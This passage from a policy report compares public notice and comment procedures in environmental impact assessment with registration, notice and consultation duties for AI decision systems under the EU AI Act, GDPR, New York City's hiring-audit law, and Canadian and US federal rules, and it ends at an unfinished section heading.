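A provider can treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, perhaps because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register that conclusion. Without these entries, the public could not count how many companies had exempted themselves. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement, but EU lawmakers kept it in the Digital Omnibus, though Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that providers now have to supply less information.

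Some governments already keep their own registers. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020 and the Netherlands started a national one in 2022, while the UK requires central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools. The usual problem is that registers are incomplete, since each department decides what to report. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and a spokesperson said the March 2026 edition documented a record number. But City & State New York (2026), covering a follow-up by state auditors that August, reported that the city still relied on its agencies to declare the tools they use. A growing list may mean that agencies are using more AI or that they are reporting more of what they use.

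### Notice to the individual

American water suppliers must publish an annual report. When they break a standard, they must also notify their customers, within 24 hours if the danger is immediate, so that households can take precautions such as boiling their water. EPA's *Public Notification Rule* requires ten elements in the notice, including a description of the violation and the contaminant. The agency says that customers need to know what happened and what to do about it.

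From 2 December 2027, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make decisions about them or to help make them. In policing, the rules on police data apply instead, and these let governments delay or withhold the information.

A person will learn from the notice that a system is in use, but the notice need not include how often the system makes mistakes or whether it made one about her. A job applicant who reads that an employer "uses AI to assist recruitment" can do little with that sentence alone. It is useful mainly because it lets her ask for an explanation or take her case to a group collecting similar ones. Most of the people TransUnion had wrongly matched with a terrorist list could do neither, because they did not know about the match.

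The Act has no equivalent of the water notice. If a provider discovers that its system has been misjudging people, it must correct the fault and inform deployers, and it must report serious incidents to the regulator. Neither the provider nor the deployer has to tell the people the system misjudged.

| Right in EU law | Who receives the information | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | The person concerned, on request | May 2018 |
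| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The person concerned, on request | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027, depending on the reading |
| Notice that a system is in use (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | Everyone about whom the system helps to decide | 2 December 2027 |
| EU database (AI Act, Articles 49 and 71) | Anyone, except for police, migration and border entries | 2 December 2027 |

### New York City's hiring law

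New York City's Local Law 144 combines compulsory publication with individual notice. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor audit the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool.

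The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, which is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

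Within months of the law taking effect, 155 students searched for these documents as job applicants would. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would have to audit it. An employer that has posted no audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true.

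Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. A year of daily fines could cost at most $547,500, while a published audit might give evidence to someone suing for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more. In the audits the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers replaced each old audit with the new one, and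 one audit disappeared from its website before the team had saved a proper copy.

The figures were often incomplete because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio between their selection rates is 0.9, above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all were women the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 45 in 150 and the ratio 0.6. That is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data on this scale could hide breaches of the rule in many of the audits.

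The city was slow to notice any of this. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same companies' audits. The state's auditors also called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. This mattered because the department waited for complaints before it acted, and an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to complain.

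The department accepted most of the recommendations. Since then it has gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. More inspectors could find employers who are ignoring the law, but they could do little about an employer who says its managers give the software's score no more weight than the interview, because the city's rules don't require that employer to have the software audited or to notify anyone.

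## Public comment on environmental assessments

A job applicant in New York who finds an employer's bias audit online can complain to the city, but nobody has to respond to her criticisms of the audit. Environmental law, by contrast, has generally required agencies to respond to criticism of their draft environmental reviews before making a decision.

In the United States, the Council on Environmental Quality set the lasting form of this procedure in its 1978 regulations. The Council has since withdrawn them, but they still matter because most research on American comment periods covers the years when they applied, and because agencies can still choose to follow the old routine.

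### From the notice to the final statement

Under the 1978 regulations, the public could comment on an EIS twice, first after the notice of intent and again on the draft. Both were announced in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, which few residents read, so agencies also had to write to anyone who had asked to hear about the project. For projects with local effects, the regulations suggested newspaper notices, letters to nearby owners and occupants, and signs at the site. The agency chose which of these to use, so a tenant two streets from a planned rail yard might or might not hear about it.

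The usual minimum of 45 days for comments on a draft left little time to read it. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, measured the length of 27 drafts for water and energy projects in California. Even without appendices and references, the median draft was 475 pages long and the longest was 2,269. A resident would have to read more than ten pages a day to finish the median draft in 45 days, which would leave no time to write a comment.

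Anyone could comment, but an agency owed a proper answer only to "substantive" comments. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages about a tenth of US land, defined the term in a 2008 handbook. A comment was substantive if it gave a reason to doubt the draft's facts or methods, supplied relevant new information, or proposed a reasonable alternative that the draft had not studied. Merely supporting or opposing the project did not count. For example, an agency did not have to answer a comment that only asked it not to dam a valley, but it did have to answer one pointing out that its flood data stopped in 1996 and that the river had flooded twice since. Under this test, one person with relevant evidence counted for more than a thousand people who objected without giving an argument.

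The agency could respond to a substantive comment by changing the project or its alternatives, studying a new alternative, improving its analysis, correcting a fact, or explaining why the comment called for none of these. An agency could meet its obligation by choosing the last option every time, as long as it gave adequate reasons.

The final statement included the comments, or summaries of them, together with the agency's responses, usually in an appendix. If the draft needed only small corrections, the agency could attach a list of them instead of rewriting the draft. If the project changed substantially or significant new information emerged, the agency had to publish a supplement and invite comments again. The agency did not have to show in one place which changes came from the public, so a commenter who wanted to know whether her letter had made a difference had to find the response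 to it and then compare the draft with the final statement, both very long documents.

### After the Council withdrew its rules

The Council on Environmental Quality's power to bind other agencies rested on an order that President Carter signed in 1977. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the following month the Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) deleted all the rules, including those on comments, effective 11 April. The Council invited comments on this decision and received more than 108,000, according to *Plan to End NEPA's Regulatory Reign of Terror Is Finalized* in the science magazine *Eos*. The Council's final rule of the same title (January 2026) adopted the withdrawal "without changes".

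Agencies then had only NEPA's text to follow, which gives other public bodies a larger role than residents. In the version that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces, the lead agency must obtain comments from any federal agency with legal authority over an environmental effect or special expertise in it, and must publish official comments with the statement. It only has to ask everyone else for comments in response to the notice of intent. People living below a dam would therefore have no right to see the draft, though a wildlife agency would have a right to be consulted.

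Several departments rewrote their procedures accordingly. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* lists 2025 procedures that narrow opportunities for comment and make publishing a draft optional. The Interior Department, whose bureaus manage much of the country's public land, moved most of its procedures from its regulations into a handbook. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the change final in February 2026. JD Supra's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures*, a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that Interior's bureaus must ask for comments in the notice of intent but need not ask again or circulate a draft. Goldberg Segalla's *Department of Interior Overhauls NEPA Regulations* notes that the bureaus need not ask for comments at all on the shorter environmental assessments.

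Bureaus may still ask for public comment, and some have. PolicyRisk's *EPA Drops Impact Reports on Bases, Oil, and Rail Projects Nationwide* reports that the Bureau of Reclamation, which is part of Interior, took comments until 2 March 2026 on a draft about how to run the Colorado River's reservoirs. Seven states depend on that river, and they would have objected if the bureau had kept the draft to itself. People near a gravel pit have no such influence, and they lose most when comment becomes discretionary. Time pressure also discourages agencies from asking. WilmerHale notes that a developer can now pay for an accelerated review, in which the agency must finish the EIS within a year of the notice of intent. A 45-day comment period would take up an eighth of that year, not counting the time needed to read the comments.

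In December 2025 two environmental groups sued the Interior Department, arguing among other things that it had not reasonably explained why it was reducing participation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) has since changed the rules again. Its supporters said it would write public comment into NEPA. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argued in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the bill put speed first and kept early engagement to a minimum. Both could be right, since a law can guarantee a comment period but leave little time for it. Much will depend on how agencies redraft their procedures.

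### Article 6 of the Aarhus Convention and the Escazú Agreement

European countries cannot drop the comment stage so easily, because Article 6 of the Aarhus Convention requires it for decisions on listed activities, such as large power stations and landfills, and on others that may significantly affect the environment. The authority must tell the public concerned about the proposal early, by public notice or individually, and let them see the relevant documents free of charge. Any member of the public may then submit comments they consider relevant. The treaty does not require these comments to be substantive, although a vague comment will probably achieve as little in Europe as in the United States.

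The treaty requires "reasonable" time but sets no minimum number of days. In a case about a landfill in Lithuania, the convention's compliance committee found that ten working days was too short for people to study the documents and prepare. EU law now gives the public at least 30 days to comment on an environmental assessment, compared with 45 under the old American rule.

Article 6 is stricter about timing and requires participation to come early, "when all options are open". In 2008 Slovakia's nuclear regulator approved changes to two unfinished reactors at Mochovce without consulting the public. People could take part only later, in the decision on whether to let the plant operate. The compliance committee held that this was too late, because few options remain once a reactor is half built. The committee does allow governments to decide in stages. A country may choose a waste policy and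 later pick a landfill site without reopening the policy, provided the public could take part in both decisions.

The European authority must then take "due account" of the outcome and publish its decision with reasons. It may reject every comment, but it must explain how it considered them in making its choice. This duty resembles the American duty to respond, except that it applies to the decision as well as the study.

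The Escazú Agreement, a treaty for Latin America and the Caribbean in force since 2021, requires authorities to try to identify the people a project directly affects and to support vulnerable groups in taking part. Authorities must also adapt the process to people's social, cultural and geographical circumstances, and help those who mainly speak a language other than the official one. An authority that published a 500-page study in Spanish for a village that speaks Quechua would not meet this standard. The treaty is too recent for good evidence on whether authorities comply, but it addresses a weakness in the American and Aarhus procedures, which largely leave people to notice the project and understand the documents by themselves.

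### Whether comments change the assessment

Ulibarri and colleagues tested the effect of comments on American environmental impact statements. They identified 47 federal water and energy projects in California with final statements from 2012 to 2017, and could obtain the draft, the comments and the final version for 27 of them. They trained a program to sort sentences into seven subjects, such as water, habitat and climate change, and compared how much of each document dealt with each subject. If commenters wrote mostly about air pollution and the agency responded, the final version should have devoted a larger share of its text to air pollution than the draft did.

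The comments often had a different emphasis from the drafts, but the final statements kept almost exactly the drafts' emphasis. The researchers could not distinguish the average change from zero for any of the seven subjects.

This measure can miss important corrections. If a draft predicts that a dam will kill 5% of young salmon and a biologist shows that the true figure is nearer 20%, the agency could correct the number, and even change its conclusion, without adding a sentence. The researchers acknowledged the problem, though they saw no major reversals in the cases they read themselves. They also excluded the appendices, where agencies put their responses to comments. The study, which covers 27 projects from one state, is decent evidence that comments seldom redirect an agency's attention, but much weaker evidence about whether they correct its mistakes.

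Eckerd (2014), cited by Ulibarri and colleagues, found that agencies gave only minimal acknowledgement to more than half of the comments on federal statements, and to up to 80% at some of them. Some of these comments were presumably bare statements of support or opposition, which the agencies did not have to answer more fully.

Broader research on participation is more encouraging. In *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Beierle and Cayford collected 239 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions over about thirty years, ranging from public hearings to mediated negotiations. They scored each case on whether it brought public values into the decision, improved its quality, reduced conflict, built trust and informed people. Most results were good, and they depended less on the type of dispute than on how the process ran, especially whether the agency responded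 to participants and whether people had a real chance to deliberate. Negotiations and consensus-seeking committees did better than hearings, but they involved few people, who sometimes reached agreement by leaving out a difficult issue or an awkward group.

Beierle and Cayford had to rely on what scholars chose to describe, and scholars tend to write up cases that went well. They also had no comparable set of decisions made without public participation. Their comparison between types of process is therefore more reliable than the high overall success rate.

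A panel of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the field in a 2008 report, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*. The panel drew on comparisons of many cases, experiments on how small groups reason, and practitioners' experience. It concluded that participation, when agencies do it well, improves the quality of decisions, their legitimacy, and people's capacity to take part in later ones, but that participation done badly can leave people less trusting than before. The panel warned agencies against treating participation as "merely a formal procedural requirement".

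The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Ulibarri and colleagues studied letters about a nearly finished document, while the best results in Beierle and Cayford's collection came from people who met together before the decision was made. Hansen and colleagues (2013) similarly found that impact statements had little influence on regulators' decisions, but that the working groups preparing them did influence those decisions. An AI law that copied only the 45-day window for letters would adopt the part of environmental participation with the least evidence behind it.

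### Who comments

*Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) used the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston to match people who spoke about housing proposals to voter records. Nearly three quarters of the speakers owned their homes, compared with fewer than half of registered voters. Speakers were also older and more likely to be men. About 15% supported the housing under discussion and more than 60% opposed it, although most voters in the area had chosen in a 2010 referendum to keep a state law that promotes affordable housing.

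These were local hearings, not NEPA reviews, but the cause of the bias applies to both. Neighbours know that a block of flats will spoil their view, but the families who would live there do not yet know that they will, so they do not attend. Making attendance easier does not solve this. When the meetings moved online during the pandemic, the same research group found that the speakers were much the same sort of people as before. A comment period on an AI system for screening tenants would probably have a worse version of this problem, because landlords would know that the system affected them and future applicants would not.

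Written comments favour organisations. Golden (1998), as summarised by Ulibarri and colleagues, found that businesses sent federal agencies many more comments than individual citizens did. Eckerd found that under NEPA, organised interest groups were more likely than individual residents to receive a substantive response. The difference could be due to prejudice, or to groups employing people who know what counts as a substantive comment.

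Mass comment campaigns try to make up for this with numbers. A group drafts a letter, thousands of supporters sign it, and the agency typically treats all the copies as one comment. The 108,000 comments on the withdrawal of the Council's rules did not save them. Volume may have helped in 2000, when the US Forest Service received more than a million comments, most of them in favor of stronger protection, on its draft plan to stop building roads in undeveloped parts of the national forests. The final plan also banned most logging in those areas and extended the protection to Alaska's Tongass forest, on which the draft had put off a decision. But the Clinton administration was already sympathetic, and the Trump administration had already made up its mind about the Council's rules. Two cases are limited evidence, but large numbers of comments seem to help officials do what they are already inclined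 to do.

### The argument for indirect effects

Critics take this as proof that public comment is a formality. Eckerd and Heidelberg (2019) describe a trap in which agencies rarely offer participation unless the law requires it, and managers come to see required participation as another hurdle to clear. Defenders reply that a comment period has most of its effect before it opens and after it closes.

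Officials have reason to anticipate objections before the comment period opens, which Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge complicates their own result. By 2019 agencies had been writing impact statements for nearly half a century, and their staff and consultants knew what would upset people. They had also learned from scoping what the public cared about before drafting began. A draft that hardly changes might therefore already reflect the criticism. The researchers could not check this, since agencies publish little about how they prepare a draft. They did notice that a statement might mention ten or more options considered during scoping while the draft seriously considered only one or two of them, which suggests that some agencies had settled the main question before the public saw anything.

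The best account of how agencies anticipate public criticism is Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. Taylor argued that NEPA strengthened the ecologists inside these agencies, because their colleagues knew that outsiders could expose a weak study and, under the law at the time, challenge it in court. His evidence is detailed but covers two agencies in NEPA's early years. Anticipation is easier to see when an agency changes a project, for example by moving a road away from a wetland so that the effects are no longer significant and it need not write a full environmental impact statement. The change helps the wetland, though the agency may have made it to save money and not because it feared public criticism. The hardest claim to test is that agencies drop bad projects altogether, because a project dropped early leaves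 no statement to study.

There is a stronger case that comments matter later, in court. In lawsuits brought before 3 December 2026, courts generally judged an agency on the documents it had when it made its decision. If someone wrote to the agency about missing flood data, both the letter and the agency's reply became part of that record, and a judge could hold a weak reply against the agency years later. For projects whose comment period falls after that date, people can sue only over issues they raised themselves, so even a form letter may be worth signing if it lists the right objections.

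David Bookbinder, a lawyer who opposed BAAJA, wrote in an October 2026 memo on the bill that a slow review also gives local groups time to organise and explain the project to their neighbours. Shorter deadlines take away some of that time. He also predicted that agencies would put "absolutely minimal effort" into their reviews once courts could no longer cancel a permit over a bad one. Courts lost that power on 3 December 2026. If agencies listened early mainly because they feared judges, their drafts should get noticeably worse over the next few years. But the drafts should stay about as good for as long as agencies keep their ecologists if the agencies listened because those ecologists had become hard to ignore.

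## The duty to consult in AI impact assessments

Lawmakers who adapted the impact assessment from environmental law to AI mostly left out the public comment period. The 2018 proposal that Reisman and colleagues wrote for the AI Now Institute included one, but the schemes that the EU, Canada and the US federal government have since adopted all fall well short of that proposal.

### AI Now's procedure

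An agency would begin by publishing its own definition of an "automated decision system", because the definition determines which tools the public hears about. A definition that is too broad would require impact assessments even for spell-checkers, while one that is too narrow might miss software that assigns children to schools. An agency would have to publish its definition even if it believed it had no such systems, so that outsiders could dispute that.

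The agency would then disclose each system it used or planned to use, with its purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable. It would consult affected communities while assessing each system's likely errors, biases and harms, and explain how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. The public could comment on these documents one at a time or all together before the agency committed itself.

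A rule that covered only purchases would have missed some systems. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council, and the mayor's office let the contract expire only after journalists exposed it. Seattle's police got a surveillance drone through a federal grant. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted an assessment before deployment regardless of how the agency got the system.

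After the comment period, people could complain to an oversight body or go to court if the agency had hidden a system, accepted the vendor's sweeping trade secrecy claims, or overlooked a serious problem. They could also stop the agency from using a system that failed to benefit the communities it affected. NEPA offers no precedent for this last power. A closer model is a 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, that requires elected supervisors to approve new surveillance technology before officials use it.

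The proposal's comment stage would require less of the agency than NEPA's did. It sets no minimum length for the comment period and does not require a written answer to each substantive comment, so someone whose point the agency ignored would have to bring a challenge to get a reply. But the agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, and take comments again each time. This suits software because a vendor may retrain a model, or an office may start using it on different people, whereas a dam stays much the same once it is built.

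### Seeking people's views under the GDPR

The EU's existing duty to consult is in the GDPR and applies to companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 35(9), an organisation that carries out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. It can limit the consultation to protect commercial or public interests, or the security of its systems.

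The organisation itself judges what consultation is appropriate. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 suggest methods such as surveying future customers or putting questions to staff representatives. Under the guidelines, an organisation should record its reasons if it consults nobody or goes ahead against the views it received. Acceptable reasons for not consulting include the secrecy of a business plan or disproportionate effort. These explanations usually stay in the organisation's files, and regulators normally see a data protection impact assessment only if they ask for it or the organisation finds a high risk it cannot reduce.

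A standard form could make a missing consultation easier to spot, because an inspector would notice an empty box sooner than a missing paragraph in a document that each company lays out in its own way. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, published a draft DPIA template. The accompanying explainer (EDPB, 2026) has a separate heading for the views of data subjects or their representatives. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the organisation must explain there why it did or did not consider their participation appropriate. The EDPB took comments until 9 June 2026 and planned to finalise the template afterwards. National authorities would then adopt it or make their own forms compatible with it.

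Article 35(9) covers only people whose data the organisation uses, so a welfare office that stops a mother's benefits need not seek anyone's views on behalf of her children unless it also uses data about them.

### From a clause to a recital

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. In a June 2022 debate on amendments, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, called this a crucial gap, according to Agence Europe.

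In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding a duty to consult to the AI Act. Its text (available on EUR-Lex) would have covered public and private deployers of nearly all the high-risk systems in Annex III. While writing the assessment, a deployer would have had to notify the regulator and "relevant stakeholders", and involve representatives of the people likely to be affected "to best extent possible". They would have had six weeks to respond, compared with the 45 days American agencies used to allow for comments on a draft environmental impact statement.

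Even this clause was narrower than an environmental comment period. It listed equality bodies, consumer and data protection agencies, employers' organisations and trade unions as examples of whom to involve, but did not open the process to individuals. The deployer did not have to respond to the comments it received, and small and medium-sized firms could skip the consultation. Parliament went further than NEPA in one respect, since a deployer would have had to refrain from using the system if it could not produce a detailed plan to reduce the harms it had identified.

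Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments* (September 2023) reports on a letter that more than sixty organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, sent to the negotiators while Parliament and national governments were still negotiating the Act. The final Act made an assessment compulsory but did not include the consultation the organisations had asked for.

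The amended *Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to score people's credit or set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. From 2 December 2027, a bank will have to assess its credit model, but a supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applicants will not, even though hiring is on the high-risk list. Parliament's version would have covered both.

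The deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they risk
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve it before the system goes live. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an assessment that it or the provider has already done.

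The people affected have no part in any of these steps. Parliament's clause survives only as a sentence in the Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 96* page. Under it, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate", particularly in the public sector. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The only reason the sentence gives for involving people is to collect information the deployer needs, so a deployer that thinks it already knows enough has no reason to consult them.

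The European Parliament also wanted employers to consult workers' representatives, and try to reach an agreement with them, before using a high-risk system at work. The final AI Act requires employers only to inform them, although national law may require more. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technology that monitors employees.

The older GDPR clause is therefore the stronger of the two for people scored by an AI system. The July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex allow a deployer to refer to its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in its fundamental rights impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. If a welfare department has recorded claimants' views in its DPIA, the regulator may now see that record without requesting it. But the department could equally copy a two-line explanation of why it consulted nobody.

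### The draft template and the advice to researchers

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use, which the AI Office wrote with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the list in Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers who must make an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. The announcement mentions no question or guidance about consulting affected people. Article 27(1) does not mention consultation, so a form that kept strictly to its list would have no question about it.

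The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their own systems. It promised to balance sectors, sizes and countries if too many volunteered. It did not invite the people whom those systems assess. The trial should therefore show whether deployers find the form easy to complete, but probably not whether borrowers or claimants would recognise the harms described in the completed forms.

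Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027, so groups that represent affected people can still ask for a question about consultation. The AI Office cannot create a new legal duty through a form meant to help deployers carry out existing ones, but it could ask whether the deployer involved representatives of affected people and, if not, why not, as the EDPB's draft does. Answering would take a few minutes, and regulators could then count how many deployers had consulted anyone. dpdenxarxa.cat's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form, already combines the two assessments and has a heading for the "opinion of data subjects" in the data protection part.

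The network of Europe's national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), asked the Commission to consult the public on the template, which the Commission is now doing. ENNHRI also wanted assessment writers to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does, and wanted the Commission to make clear that the main purpose of a FRIA is to prevent violations. However, Article 27 requires the deployer to plan what it will do once a harm has occurred, but does not explicitly require it to plan how to avoid the harm.

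Since May, EU-funded researchers have had fuller advice in a note that the law professor Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research department. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides questionnaires for researchers and project reviewers and has a separate section on the role of participation. Mantelero had already set out the elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). The 2026 note is not official EU guidance and does not bind deployers, though its method is meant to fit the AI Act.

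*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method in which the assessor rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. An average could hide a grave effect on one right behind mild effects on five others. Affected people are likely to know more than the assessor about severity. An official might rate a two-week delay in a benefit payment as minor, while a claimant knows that it means missing the rent.

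### Canada, the United States and the Council of Europe

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to most federal departments. Before putting a system into use, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. The department also earns points for safeguards, including consulting people inside and outside government. If it earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points, the system's impact score drops by 15%.

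A system with a score of 55% is at level three, where a human must make the final decision, but the deduction lowers it to level two, where the software may decide alone. Consultation can therefore help a department remove the official from the decision, which the people it consulted probably did not intend. The directive sets no public comment period, and the results appear only after the department has finished the assessment.

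The US federal government briefly had a firmer duty to consult. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies are run, issued a memorandum on their use of AI. Agencies had to consult affected communities about systems with a significant effect on people's rights, such as those that help decide who gets benefits, and take the feedback into account. Each agency could choose its method, from public hearings and requests for written comments to usability tests and customer feedback. A usability test checks whether people can operate a system but, unlike a hearing, does not let them argue that the agency should not use it at all.

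Agencies had until December 2024 to comply, and in April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum. The new one still requires an impact assessment for what it calls high-impact AI, but agencies need to seek feedback only where appropriate. They must seek it from "end users and the public" instead of affected communities, and in a benefits office the end users may be the caseworkers, not the people applying for benefits. Neither memorandum required agencies to publish their assessments, even in final form. An incoming administration could withdraw the duty without going through Congress, as with the rules on NEPA comments.

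The most detailed official method for consulting people is HUDERIA, adopted in November 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It is used to assess what an AI system may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and one of its four parts covers engaging stakeholders. The project team identifies whom the system may affect, considers how its own background might limit its judgement, and chooses a form of engagement that suits its aims. The method is voluntary. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI binds the countries that ratify it and requires risk assessments to consider the perspectives of people whose rights are at stake, but again only "where appropriate".

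The table compares the binding schemes and AI Now's proposal with NEPA under the rules that the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew in April 2025.

| Scheme | Public notice | Published draft | Comment | Duty to respond | Publication of the assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEPA, 1978 rules | Yes | Yes | Open to anyone | Yes, to substantive comments | In full |
| AI Now's proposal | Yes | Yes | Open to anyone | Not specified | Yes |
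| GDPR, Article 35 | No | No | Views sought "where appropriate" | No | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 27 | No | No | Optional | No | Summary, for most public bodies |
| Canada's directive | No | No | Optional, but earns points | No | Final results |
| US memorandum, 2024 | Yearly list of systems | No | Required if rights are at stake | Agency must consider feedback | Not required |
| US memorandum, 2025 | Yearly list of systems | No | Where appropriate | No | Not required |

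### Voluntary or compulsory consultation

EU lawmakers were worried about the cost of the AI Act even without a duty to consult. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which became the Digital Omnibus on AI, describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and note that most companies in the EU are small. Businesses have similar complaints about the forms they already fill in. IAB Europe (2026), which represents the online advertising industry, objected that the EDPB's draft template asks for substantially more information than the GDPR requires.

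Consultation is most burdensome when many small deployers use the same product. If 300 town councils buy one system for ranking housing applications and each consults for six weeks, they will ask much the same questions 300 times, and tenants' groups will soon stop answering. Providers also update software far more often than motorways are rebuilt, so a fresh consultation for each update would mean consulting continuously. Some systems also work less well once people understand them. A welfare office that told claimants exactly which patterns its fraud detector looks for would help the few who cheat avoid detection.

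A well-designed duty could avoid much of this burden. The councils could consult once about the shared product, perhaps through their national association, and each could then ask its residents only about what it planned to do differently. Article 27 already allows a deployer to reuse an assessment in similar cases. An update would reopen the consultation only if it substantially changed the system's purpose, its error rates or the people it covered, as with supplements under the old NEPA rules. A fraud team could disclose how often its detector wrongly flags honest people without revealing the patterns it looks for.

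Parliament's exemption for small firms is harder to defend, because it depended on company size rather than the number of people at risk. An online lender with 60 employees can score hundreds of thousands of applicants. The American rule on drinking water reports set its thresholds by the number of people a supplier served, which better indicates how many people a mistake could affect.

The main argument for a duty to consult is that deployers have the least incentive to do so when consultation matters most. The deployer bears the expense and delay, while most of the benefit goes to people the system would otherwise have misjudged. A deployer that expects strong objections also has the most to lose by asking. When the US Interior Department made public comment on drafts optional, people without political influence stood to lose the most, and most people scored by AI systems also lack such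 influence.

A duty to consult would also help regulators. A market surveillance authority that receives a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) has only the deployer's account of who might be harmed and how badly. If the deployer also had to pass on the objections it received, the authority could compare them with the deployer's account and would know which assessments to question first.

A duty to consult can produce empty consultation, as NEPA's comment periods sometimes did. But a requirement to consult only "where appropriate" lets an organisation decide that consultation is never appropriate, and nobody outside will know. A reasonable compromise would require public bodies, and companies whose systems assess large numbers of people, to consult representatives of those people and publish a reasoned reply. Other deployers would only have to tell the regulator why they had not consulted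 anyone.

The timing would also need to change. Article 27 requires an assessment before the deployer first uses the system, but by then the deployer may already have signed a five-year contract and trained its staff. AI Now put the comment period before the purchase, when an agency could still choose a different product or decide it did not need one.

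## What happened when affected people were consulted about AI systems

The law mostly leaves organisations to decide whether to consult anyone about an AI system, and few publish what they heard or what they did in response. The available evidence comes from a survey of developers, a well-documented welfare project in Amsterdam, and nearly a decade of experience in American cities that review surveillance technology in public.

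### How often developers involve affected people

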